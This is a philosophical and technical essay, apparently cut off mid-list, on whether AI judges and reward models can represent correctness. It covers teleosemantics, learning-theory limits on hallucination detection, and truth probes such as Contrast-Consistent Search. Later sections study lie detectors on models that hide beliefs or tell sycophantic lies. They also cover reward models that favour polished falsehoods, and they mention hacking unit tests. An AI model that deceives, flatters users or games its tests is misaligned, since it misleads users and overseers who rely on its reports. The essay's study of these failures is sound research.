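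Defenders disagree about what the frog's signal means. Millikan looks at how the rest of the frog used the signal. The stomach could use it only if it led to something nourishing, so she concludes that it means roughly "frog food". Karen Neander looks at what the detector can respond to, and concludes that the signal means something small, dark and moving. On her view, a frog that eats a pellet has perceived it correctly, even though the pellet isn't food.

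A toy that Elliott Sober described in 1984 helps to distinguish the candidate answers. It contains balls of different sizes and layers with holes, and when a child shakes it, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. All the smallest balls are green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects *for* smallness, because a small red ball would also fall through and a large green one would not. Similarly, suppose the food in the pond had not been small and dark, and the small dark things had not been food. Frogs that went after the food would have lived. That favours Millikan's answer, though Fodor would say that we have chosen the description "food" ourselves, since evolution depends only on the causes, however we describe them.

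### Errors that the system can detect

Mark Bickhard, a psychologist and philosopher, thinks that a creature's history can't explain what makes its representations right or wrong. Suppose a creature came together by chance a moment ago and is identical, molecule for molecule, to a frog. It has no ancestors, so on Millikan's theory its heart has no function and its eyes can't misrepresent anything, although it behaves exactly as the frog does. Bickhard concludes that the supposed norm makes no difference to the animal. A biologist who knows the frog's past can say that the frog was wrong about the pellet, but the frog can't use that past.

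His own account starts from action. When the frog sees something small and moving, it anticipates that flicking its tongue will end in eating. If it flicks and ends up in some other condition, the anticipation was false, and the frog itself can respond by spitting out the pellet or trying something else. No inner judge has to recognise the failure, because the frog was already set up to do one thing if the flick ended in eating and another if it did not, and which it does depends only on the condition it ends in.

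Bickhard's proposal explains how an animal could learn from its mistakes without a teacher, but it makes error depend on outcomes that can affect the animal. If a pellet tasted like a fly and had no bad effects for a week, a frog that ate it would have no sign of its mistake during that time. Bickhard could answer that an error need only be detectable in principle, and that hunger would eventually reveal this one. This answer is harder to apply to a claim about 2010, which can be false even if believing it never causes a later action to fail.

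Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, argues that a language model's words may well be about the world, but that it doesn't follow that the model can detect and repair a new error. He calls this ability corrective control and assigns it to the whole arrangement of model, tools, records and reviewers available for a task. In one of his examples, a laboratory with a calibrated instrument and a language model that has seen many laboratory reports can both produce the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". The sentence is true under the same conditions in both cases, but only the laboratory has a way for the actual amount of lead to change what it reports.

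By Bickhard's standard, a reward model that only outputs a number can't be wrong in its own terms, because it anticipates nothing. A judge that predicts a program will return 5, then runs it and gets 3, comes closer to meeting that standard. Reynolds's distinction suits judges better, since people can act on a reward model's number and lose money, whether or not the loss is ever fed back to the model.

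### Norms in a shared practice

In his own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, Kripke gives up the search for a fact about the individual. Other people accept the woman as someone who means addition if her answers usually agree with theirs, and they correct her when she says 115. Like the diarist with his S, a person considered in isolation can't be held to any rule.

Kripke was careful not to say that 125 is the right answer to 68 + 57 *because* most people give it, but critics still challenge him on this point. A community, like an individual, has given only finitely many answers, so the sceptic can ask whether everyone has meant quus rather than plus. A whole community can also make the same mistake in a long calculation.

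How much a community can settle depends on the question. English spelling is whatever writers of English accept, so if they all changed to "recieved", it would be correct. The practice of English speakers also helps determine what "received the Rosenblatt Award in 2010" means, but given that meaning, who received it depends on what happened. If everybody came to believe that somebody else had received it, everybody would be wrong. The question of which of two condolence letters is better may be more like spelling, except that the community might not agree on an answer.

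Barman and colleagues note that speakers are continually corrected by other speakers, while a model under test is scored against a benchmark, which they call a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases. Speakers can still correct the benchmark. When the reviewers of SimpleQA found that a reference answer was wrong, they treated it as a mistake and not as a new definition of "correct".

### Can training play the part of selection?

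If a history of selection can give a frog's state a function, training might do the same for a network. Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how the symbols in a computer could mean anything apart from what its users take them to mean, and compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask the same question about language models, which work with vectors, or lists of numbers. They distinguish five things people call grounding and argue that only one, the link between a representation and what it refers to, solves Harnad's problem. The others, such as the link from a word to an image or a database entry, only connect one representation to another.

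The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for this link. An internal state must have a suitable causal and informational relation to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

For the first condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that models train on text written by people who deal with the world. This connection to the world is indirect, but most people can think about enriched uranium even though they have only read or heard about it.

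The second condition is harder to meet, because a model's immediate task is to predict the next token. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) observes that this first stage of training changes the model according to the probability of a word given the preceding words. Truth affects the model only through its effect on what people write. If human raters then reward true answers because they are true, truth is also part of the reason the model has its present dispositions. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that one of such a model's ultimate functions is to produce true statements, and that it misrepresents when it produces a false one. The model can have this function even if it rarely succeeds, just as the alarm of animals that flee from every rustle has the function of detecting predators even though it is usually wrong.

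#### Critics of the analogy

Cojocariu accepts that training is a kind of selection but asks what it selects against. A frog that fails to recognize flies starves, whereas a language model that writes something false about flies loses reward if a rater reads it and disapproves, so the rater is the one in contact with flies. Cojocariu illustrates this by imagining settlers who take a model from Earth to Mars, where it keeps recommending stepping outside for fresh air. The settlers' use of "outside" changes with their surroundings, but the model's changes only after somebody trains it on new text.

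The Mars case is good evidence that the model lacks what Reynolds calls corrective control, but weaker evidence that its words have no connection to the world. The advice is dangerous on Mars because it is about going outside. A settler who had slept through the journey might give the same advice on waking, and the settler's words would still be connected to the world.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them toward human beliefs as expressed in text and annotations. If so, a judge's internal state for "correct" would mean something like "people believe this". The state would then be accurate about the award whenever it matched common opinion, even if common opinion had the wrong name. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a child also learns which city is the capital of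 France by pleasing a teacher, and her belief is still about France. In a later summary on the Brains Blog, they add that a model's contents may be "alien", following features that helped in training but match no human concept. Such contents would make the second condition easier to meet, but would not help someone who wants the state to mean "true".

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence that a model understands language. For judges, grounding would explain how an internal state could be wrong by its own standard. But a verdict can be wrong without grounding. Grindrod (2024) argues that we should ask what a model's words mean, which depends on an existing language, and not about mental content. If the SimpleQA grader prints "correct" after a false answer, the word has its usual English meaning and the verdict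 is false, whatever the grader's internal states represent. A reward model's score of 2 has no such public meaning, so its users have to give it one.

#### Representing truths and having a source of them

A judge could get the truth wrong because of either of two problems, which *Language Without Propositions* (2026) treats as independent. The truth representation problem is that a model represents tokens, while only whole statements are true or false. The truth source problem is that nobody supplies the model with true statements reliably marked as true. For example, the false claim that people use only 10% of their brains may appear in its training text more often than denials of it. A model trained only on true sentences could still fail to represent what they state, and a model that represented statements perfectly could still have no way to learn which are true.

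*Language Without Propositions* attributes most invented facts to the representation problem, and describes a model that invents a fact as indifferent to the world rather than mistaken about it. But probes seem to find a difference between true and false statements in a model's activations, which makes it doubtful that models lack such representation completely. Even if the representation problem is solved, the source problem remains for a judge. It may represent the statement that Sugeno received the award and still need a document to learn that he did.

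Neither problem is about what makes the statement true. A model that is indifferent to truth may have no beliefs that could be false, but it can still print a false sentence.

### Does a reward model have approval as its function?

Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers a rater will prefer. If function comes from selection, its function would seem to be predicting approval, and it would be working properly when it gave a high score to a falsehood that raters like. The training formula supports this. For each pair, training reduces the loss

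$$L = -\ln P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

where "chosen" means the answer that the rater picked. Whether that answer is true doesn't appear in the formula.

Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, each with one true and one false answer. Raters pick the true answer in 900 pairs, but in the other 100 they prefer the false answer because it is more polished. One reward model always scores the true answer 2 points higher. Another always scores the answer that raters pick 2 points higher. With a 2-point difference, a model assigns a probability of 0.88 to raters picking the higher-scored answer, so its loss is about 0.13 when they do and 2.13 when they don't. The first model's average loss is 0.9 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 2.13, or about 0.33, and the second model's is 0.13. Training therefore favours the second. In Sober's terms, training selects for approval, and it favours true answers only in the 900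 pairs where raters prefer them, just as sorting balls by size picks out green ones only because the small balls are green.

The reward model also differs from the frog in this respect. Frogs needed food to survive, so a frog that was fooled by appearances was less likely to survive. But a reward model is trained to match the rater's choices, so it isn't penalized for an error it shares with the rater.

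The result depends on the kind of mistakes raters make. If they picked the false answer in a random tenth of the pairs, with nothing in the text to show which, no model could learn to predict those choices. The best prediction would be that raters prefer the true answer in every pair, with a probability of 0.9. A model trained to predict approval would then have to track truth, or something that accompanies truth in every pair, and its training history would fit both the function of tracking truth and the function of predicting approval. If the mistakes are systematic, a model can learn to predict them, and the history fits predicting approval better than tracking truth. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) calls it widely recognised that reward models often prefer polished, confident falsehoods, but it assumes this in its mathematical model and doesn't measure how often it happens.

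Coelho Mollo and Millière could still say that truth is the ultimate function, since the raters were told to favour it. Developers also select among finished reward models by testing them and discarding some. If they test against independently verified answers, a model that gives polished falsehoods high scores may be discarded. Coelho Mollo and Millière also describe design choices as a form of selection that AI systems share with other artefacts. This makes it plausible that a reward model has two functions that can conflict. But Kripke's point about machines then applies again, because what counts as a malfunction depends partly on what the developers wanted.

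Even a reward model whose only function is to predict approval can give a wrong verdict when it is used to judge truth. Suppose a cinema trains a model to predict ticket sales, and a newspaper uses it to choose the best film of the year. If the model ranks a bad but popular film first, it has done what the cinema trained it to do, but the newspaper has printed the wrong answer. Whether the verdict is right depends on the newspaper's question, and the model's training only helps explain the mistake.

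Some judges can learn from labels that don't depend on anyone's approval. For example, a program could label training data for a factoring verifier by multiplying each proposed pair of numbers and checking the product. That would strengthen the case that the verifier's function is to track correctness, and it would weaken Cojocariu's objection about borrowed contact with the world. But if the program accepted 1 as a factor, the verifier would learn to accept it too.

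## What a judge can learn from correct examples alone

A program that labels training data for a factoring verifier can supply wrong answers as easily as right ones. In most other subjects, true statements are much easier to collect than reliably labelled false ones, because people write encyclopedias and textbooks to record what they believe is true. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove that, in one mathematical setting, a judge usually cannot learn to recognise incorrect statements from correct ones alone, but always can if it also receives correctly labelled false statements. A hallucination, in their title, is a fluent but false output.

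### The detection game

We can number the possible statements 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each candidate in a list $L_1, L_2, L_3, \dots$ is a set of these statements and represents one way the world might be. One candidate, $K$, contains exactly the true statements. The detector has the list but isn't told which candidate is $K$.

An opponent chooses $K$ and a set $G$, which contains everything a language model can output. The opponent then shows the detector one member of $K$ at each step, in any order and with repeats allowed, as long as every member appears eventually. The detector can ask whether a statement belongs to $G$ or to a particular candidate. After each step $t$ it gives a verdict $d_t$, which is 1 for "all true" and 0 for "hallucinates". It succeeds if there is some step $t^*$ after which every verdict is right:

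$$d_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } G \subseteq K \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{for all } t > t^*$$

This definition of success is generous. The detector can take as long as it needs, has unlimited computing power, and doesn't have to identify when it has reached $t^*$.

In 1967, the mathematician E. Mark Gold studied a similar game called identification in the limit. It has no $G$, and the learner must eventually settle on the candidate that is $K$. Karbasi and colleagues first prove that a single detector can work for every $K$ in the list, every $G$ and every order of examples exactly when a learner can identify $K$ in the limit. Their second theorem shows that a successful detector exists for every list of candidates if the opponent must go through the whole domain and correctly label each statement as true or false.

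### Gold's example

Suppose the statements are the whole numbers from 1 upwards, and $K$ is either some finite set of numbers or the set of all numbers. Let $G$ be all numbers. The model hallucinates if $K$ is finite, and otherwise everything it outputs is true. The opponent can defeat any detector in this way:

1. Show the number 1 repeatedly until the verdict is "hallucinates". A successful detector must give this verdict at some point, because $K$ could be the set containing only 1.
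2. Show 2, 3, 4 and so on until the verdict changes to "all true". This must happen too, because the sequence would eventually include every number. Suppose it happens at 50.
3. Show 50 repeatedly until the verdict changes back, as it must, because $K$ could be the numbers from 1 to 50.
4. Continue with 51, 52 and so on until the next change, and repeat this pattern forever.

Each round ends after finitely many steps and adds at least one new number, so every number appears eventually. So $K$ is the set of all numbers and the right verdict is "all true", but the detector keeps returning to "hallucinates". Asking about $G$ or the candidates doesn't help the detector, because the answers are the same whatever $K$ is.

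If the list contained only the finite sets, a learner could guess that $K$ is the set of numbers shown so far, and would be right once every member had appeared. But *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) gives Gold's general result that no learner can identify $K$ from correct examples if the list contains every finite set and at least one infinite set.

Dana Angluin found the exact condition for identification in 1980. As Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, restate it, every candidate $L$ needs a finite "tell-tale" set $T$ of its own members, such that no other candidate $L'$ satisfies

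$$T \subseteq L' \subsetneq L$$

In Gold's example, the set of all numbers has no tell-tale, because every finite set $T$ of numbers is itself a smaller candidate. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) notes that the condition rules out even the regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. These include every finite set of strings and many infinite ones, so Gold's result applies to them.

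Some infinite lists do meet the condition. One example is the list in which $L_i$ is the set of multiples of $i$. The smallest multiple of $i$ is $i$ itself, so a learner that guesses the smallest number shown so far will eventually be right. If $K$ is the even numbers and the examples begin 6, 4, 10, 2, the guesses are 6, 4, 4, 2 and stay at 2 from then on. Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly say that no detector exists for this list, but they use it only as an illustration, and the proof of the theorem doesn't depend on it.

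### Why detection is as hard as identification

One direction of the proof turns an identifier into a detector. Suppose $K$ is the even numbers and $G$ is the multiples of 3. The detector runs the identifier, whose guess eventually settles on the even numbers. At step $t$, the detector checks whether any of the first $t$ numbers is in $G$ but not in the current guess. Once the guess has settled, it will find 3 and report a hallucination. If $G$ is the multiples of 4, it will find no such number after that point. In general, any false statement in $G$ has a position in the numbering, so the search will eventually reach it.

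The other direction turns a detector into an identifier. An identifier can start by eliminating candidates that lack one of the examples, but this step never eliminates a candidate that contains the whole correct set and more. If the correct set is the even numbers, the example 2 eliminates the multiples of 3, but no example eliminates the set of all numbers, because that set contains every even number.

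A working detector provides the missing test. The identifier runs the detector on each candidate as if the candidate were a language model's output. For the set of all numbers, the detector eventually settles on "hallucinates". At step $t$, the identifier looks through the first $t$ candidates and picks the first one that contains every example so far and that the detector labels "all true". Only finitely many wrong candidates come before $K$ in the list. Each of them eventually fails one of the two tests permanently, and $K$ eventually passes both, so the identifier settles on $K$.

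### What false statements add

The detector for labelled statements is much simpler. It outputs "all true" until it receives a statement that is labelled false and belongs to $G$, and "hallucinates" from then on. In Gold's example, if $K$ is the numbers from 1 to 3, the label "false" on 4 is enough to change its output. This detector never identifies $K$, and it ignores the statements labelled true.

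Producing true statements is easier in this setting than detecting false ones. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for every list of infinite candidate sets, a learner with only correct examples can eventually produce nothing but new true statements. Suppose $K$, the set of correct outputs, is either all numbers or the even numbers plus the first $n$ odd ones, for some unknown $n$. A generator can always output an even number that hasn't appeared yet, but a detector that has to decide whether all numbers are in $K$ faces the same problem as in Gold's example. Generating is easier than checking here, unlike in factoring, because the generator can choose safe outputs while the detector has to deal with whatever the model can output.

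The generator loses this advantage if it has to cover everything true. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) requires it to be able to produce every unseen member of $K$ and nothing false. Generators that write one token at a time, as language models do, can't meet this requirement whenever $K$ can't be identified. Adding labelled false statements makes it possible for every list.

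### How much the first theorem rules out

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the first theorem as proof that detection is impossible from correct examples alone, but omits the condition that $K$ can't be identified. The theorem also concerns all of a model's possible outputs, whereas most judges assess one answer at a time.

A trivial detector will eventually judge a single statement correctly, and keep doing so, with any list of candidates. It rejects "Michio Sugeno received the Rosenblatt Award in 2010" until that statement appears among the true ones, and accepts it afterwards. So the theorem doesn't show that single answers are impossible to judge. But this detector would be useless in practice, because it rejects every true statement it hasn't yet seen.

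An actual judge also has a finite number of weights, each stored with limited precision, so it can implement only finitely many rules. A finite list of candidates always meets Angluin's condition. For each candidate that is a proper subset of $L$, we pick one member of $L$ that the candidate lacks, and these members together form a tell-tale for $L$. The problem for such a judge is how many correct examples it would need.

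In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) study how a verifier that is given a problem and a step-by-step solution can learn to check the solution from correct examples alone. Their method accepts a solution only if every candidate rule that fits the examples would accept it. It never accepts a wrong solution if the correct rule is among the candidates, but it may reject correct ones. In the worst case, the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the number of candidate rules.

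Suppose there are a million possible rules, solutions fall into a million groups, and each rule rejects exactly one group. A correct example shows only that its own group is not the rejected one. Even after 250,000 correct examples, any verifier that accepts at least half of the correct solutions has at least a one-in-three chance of accepting wrong ones. A single solution labelled wrong would identify the rejected group. With labelled examples of both kinds, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, although that guarantee covers only new solutions from the same source.

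Balcan and colleagues also describe two cases in which a verifier can learn from few correct examples. In the first, each rule is a set of permitted steps. If there are 20 possible steps, there are $2^{20}$ rules, again about a million, but the verifier can permit only the steps it has seen, and the number of examples it needs grows with the number of possible steps. In the second, each training problem comes with a complete list of its correct solutions. Any solution not on the list is wrong, so the list provides negative examples without anyone labelling mistakes.

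A judge needs some way to learn what is incorrect, but it could get this from a complete list, an assumption about the rules, or a program that multiplies proposed factors. Karbasi and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that expert feedback is "fundamentally necessary" for detection. They also see the theorem as support for training on human feedback, but the theorem assumes correct labels, which raters who prefer polished falsehoods don't supply.

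As Kalavasis and colleagues explain, Angluin showed in 1988 that a list that is impossible to identify when an opponent chooses the order of examples remains so when the examples are independent random draws from $K$. The demand for perfection may matter more than the opponent's control over that order, since one false statement among infinitely many true ones counts as hallucination. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether a detector could tell if the share of false statements exceeds some threshold. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) relaxes the standard for generators, letting them make errors forever at a limited rate. This helps with some lists, but for at least one other, no algorithm can produce even one correct string.

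### Wrong labels and wrong examples

If someone labels a true statement in $G$ as false, the simple detector will output "hallucinates" forever. A better detector can't always avoid this. Suppose $K$ is either $\{1, 2\}$ or $\{1, 2, 3\}$, and $G$ is $\{1, 2, 3\}$. Each number is labelled once, and at most one label is wrong. If 3 is labelled "false" and the other labels fit both candidates, then either the model hallucinates or the label is wrong, and the detector receives the same information in both cases. So no guarantee can cover every list if even one label might be wrong. Karbasi and colleagues leave noisy labels as an open problem. The useful question is which lists, or what additional evidence, would make errors tolerable.

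Errors among supposedly correct examples can be just as harmful. Li and colleagues (2026) consider a case in which exactly one statement is false and the learner must find it. If all the examples are true, the learner can go through a numbered list of the statements and guess the first one that hasn't appeared as an example, and it will eventually be right. But if one false example is allowed, the opponent can show every statement, and the learner can't tell which one is false.

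In the same case, a learner can succeed with pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, even if nobody says which. The false statement is in every such pair, so the learner can identify it even if a finite number of pairs are faulty. Pairs don't help if $K$ is one of two sets, A and B, with no members in common, and every pair has one statement from each, because every pair then fits both possibilities. If the faulty pairs never stop, however slowly they accumulate, then for any two candidates some stream of pairs fits both equally well.

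### Facts without a pattern

In the second theorem, the detector eventually receives a label for every statement, so it never has to generalise. In practice, people label a small sample, and even if those labels are perfect, the judge has to assess statements outside it.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, analyse this problem with a test they call Is-It-Valid. Half of the examples are valid responses and half are random errors, and a classifier has to tell them apart after training on labelled ones. Any language model can serve as such a classifier if we count a response as valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. For a base model, which has learned only to imitate text, they prove that

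$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} - \delta$$

where err is the share of the model's responses that are wrong and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate as a classifier. $V_c$ and $E_c$ are the valid and wrong responses to a prompt $c$. The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly the model's probabilities match the training text at the chosen threshold, and is usually small after this kind of training.

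A prompt asking for a person's birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 invalid ones, the wrong dates. If the classifier is wrong on 20% of the examples and $\delta$ is 0.01, the model's error rate is at least $0.4 - 2/364 - 0.01$, or about 38%. A base model that rarely makes mistakes must therefore be a fairly good judge of validity. This is consistent with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result, because their generator can restrict itself to safe statements, while a base model has to imitate the whole range of its training text.

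Birthdays are hard for a learned judge because they follow no pattern. A judge that learns 3 July is wrong for one person learns nothing about anyone else's birthday. Even after training on a million correctly labelled birthdays, it could only guess whether a date is right for someone not in that data. Labelled falsehoods can't replace a record of each such fact.

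## Reading correctness from a model's internal states

A judge can only guess at a birthday that was not in its training data, but the language model that gave the answer may have been trained on the right date, even if it wrote a different one. Models sometimes repeat a popular misconception, or agree with a mistaken user, on questions they answer correctly in other contexts. If a model's activations differ between true and false statements, a probe could use the difference to judge the model's answers without learning any birthdays. But activations contain many patterns, and researchers need some way to find the one that separates true statements from false ones.

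### Probes that learn from labelled statements

The obvious way to read correctness from a model's internal states is to train a probe on statements labelled true or false. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) did this with a small neural network in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes their training data as 6,084 labelled statements on six subjects, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Alan Turing invented the power loom" (false). The probe read the activations at the end of each statement because information in these models flows forward, so activations at earlier words can't reflect the whole statement.

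A probe could do well on statements about cities by learning something specific to cities. Azaria and Mitchell therefore trained their probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) explains this design as a way to make the probe independent of the topic. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA 30b, their probes correctly classified 69 to 97% of the statements on unseen subjects.

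They next tested the probes on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On negated scientific facts, the probes were right only 37 to 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They then added the affirmative versions of these facts to the training data, together with 550 labelled negations about companies, but accuracy rose only to between 53 and 60%. Perhaps the probes had learned to detect how well "earth", "orbit" and "sun" go together, which is the same with or without "doesn't".

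Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would fit the labels as well as truth does, including "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed". More varied examples can rule out some of these. But people can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and most such statements are also widely accepted. We would like to use the probe on statements whose truth we don't know, where truth and common belief are most likely to differ.

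#### Later tests

The failure on negation depends on several choices, including the training data. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that a linear probe trained on affirmative and negated statements about one topic worked on both kinds of statement about other topics. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and proposes that success depends more on the language model than on the probe.

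A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* measures success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A probe trained on simple affirmative statements was almost perfect on such statements from the fourth layer onward. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. In the middle layers, the probe worked well on both kinds of statement.

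An AUROC of 0 means that the probe separates true from false negated statements perfectly but has the two groups the wrong way round, so the activations still contain information about truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* likewise concludes that a probe can fail even when another linear probe could recover the truth from the same activations. It recommends testing probes on cases where truth differs from the other properties they might have learned, since a probe that has learned the wrong property can pass any test that resembles its training data.

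*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests probes on such cases. Suppose a developer instructs a model to play someone who thinks the Earth is flat, and the model writes "The Earth is flat". The statement is false, but it is likely text in that context, it agrees with the character's beliefs, and it complies with the instruction. A probe that detects any of these three properties instead of truth would classify the statement as true. Many of the probes in the study failed to detect falsehoods from characters of this kind.

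Other results also suggest that probes depend on what their training examples looked like. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* compares probes on statements before and after various changes, and concludes that they rely on superficial resemblance. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes on Llama-3.3-70B trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but not on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all five types and sycophantic lies together did well on all of them. So a single direction in the activations can cover them all, but finding it required labelled examples of each.

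Testing a probe on a model that has learned to deceive is harder still, because someone has to establish what the model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) used 13 models with hidden beliefs that showed up in their written reasoning. Two kinds of probe, and a classifier based on the probabilities of the model's words, did much worse on these models than on models that had been told to lie. A judge that read the reasoning kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but Cooney notes that his method of verifying the beliefs favoured this judge. He concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

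### Contrast-Consistent Search

If labels are the problem, we might look for a property of truth that we can test without them. One such property is that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method based on this property, called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS).

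The method starts with yes-or-no questions, and turns each into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). The language model processes both. The two texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth, so the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe $p$ then gives each text a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

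$$L = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. The second term is there because a probe could satisfy the first by giving 0.5 to everything. Here is the loss for the pair about cats with four possible outputs of the probe:

| $p$ for "Yes" | $p$ for "No" | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
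| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

According to the last row, cats are almost certainly not mammals, yet the loss is as low as in the row above it. Even a perfect probe only sorts the answers into two groups, without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored each probe twice, treating each group as the true one in turn, and kept the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50%.

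They suggest that conjunctions could in principle show which group is true. For example, if we join one statement from each group with "and", the result is false whichever group is true, so the group the probe assigns it to should be the false one.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for their bias toward particular answers, and a probe trained on labels was right 83.7% of the time. In another test, the researchers put several wrongly answered questions before each new one. This reduced the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. CCS seems to have found what the model had stored even when its answers got worse. But correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have thrown the model off, rather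 than the wrong answers.

### Other properties that pass the same test

Burns and colleagues expected few features of a model other than truth to satisfy their conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies them. The proof is short. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number. Now consider a probe that outputs $h$ for the "Yes" text and $1 - h$ for the "No" text:

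$$\left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 + \min\{h,\, 1 - h\}^2 = 0 + 0$$

The first term is zero because the two outputs add up to 1, and the second is zero because one of them is always 0. This probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, even though it ignores what the question is about. The same argument works for any other way of dividing the questions into two groups.

A second theorem covers probes whose outputs aren't exactly 0 or 1. If we reverse the probe's answers to any questions we choose, as between the last two rows of the table, the total loss stays the same. (This requires a small correction to the second term of the loss, which otherwise favours low numbers.) So for any probe that tracks truth, and any set of answers we choose, another probe gives those answers with the same loss.

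The theorems don't show that training would find such a probe. A linear probe may be unable to read the number of letters from the activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see which properties CCS finds in practice. They took prompts containing positive or negative film reviews and added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half and "Shed" to the end of the rest. CCS identified positive reviews well on the original prompts. With the extra words, its accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts.

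No ordinary dataset has such labels, so the researchers next inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random. CCS then predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probe may have detected only whether the word in her opinion matched the word in the proposed answer, without representing the opinion itself.

A third experiment avoids this problem because Alice never states an opinion on the text in question. The prompt contains examples of her classifying texts by topic and a statement that she always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answers Alice would give about companies, and the rest gave the right ones. The probes differed only in their random starting values.

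Levinstein and Herrmann found a similar failure without planting anything. They trained CCS on simple sentences and their negations, and the probe reached a very low loss but only 50 to 57% accuracy. In the last layer, its average output was 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones. It had learned to detect negation, even though CCS subtracts each group's average activation to prevent this.

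A defender of CCS could add more rules of logic, such as the one about conjunctions. That would rule out "Banana", but a person's beliefs can satisfy every rule of logic and still be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues argue that language models need features for other people's beliefs, because text on the internet comes from political groups, religions and famous people with many different views. Burns had suggested elsewhere that only a few features would resemble truth, so someone could go through them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, but even with three, we would need something other than consistency to choose between them.

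Consistency may not explain the successes of CCS. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most and does not require probabilities to add up to 1, gave largely the same answers. Once the effect of the last word is removed, the largest remaining difference between two texts that differ only in "Yes" and "No" may be whether they are true. This would explain why the method works on clean data and why "Banana" ruins it.

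### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looked for a stronger form of consistency. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), doesn't use a probe. It searches for labels that a language model finds easy to predict from one another, and then trains the model on them. For a set $D$ of claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the search tries to maximise

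$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled claims}) - I(D)$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model assigns to a label after reading the other claims with their labels, $I(D)$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. A contradiction might be that two different answers to the same mathematics problem are both labelled "True".

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

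1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (cheating on a program's tests) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

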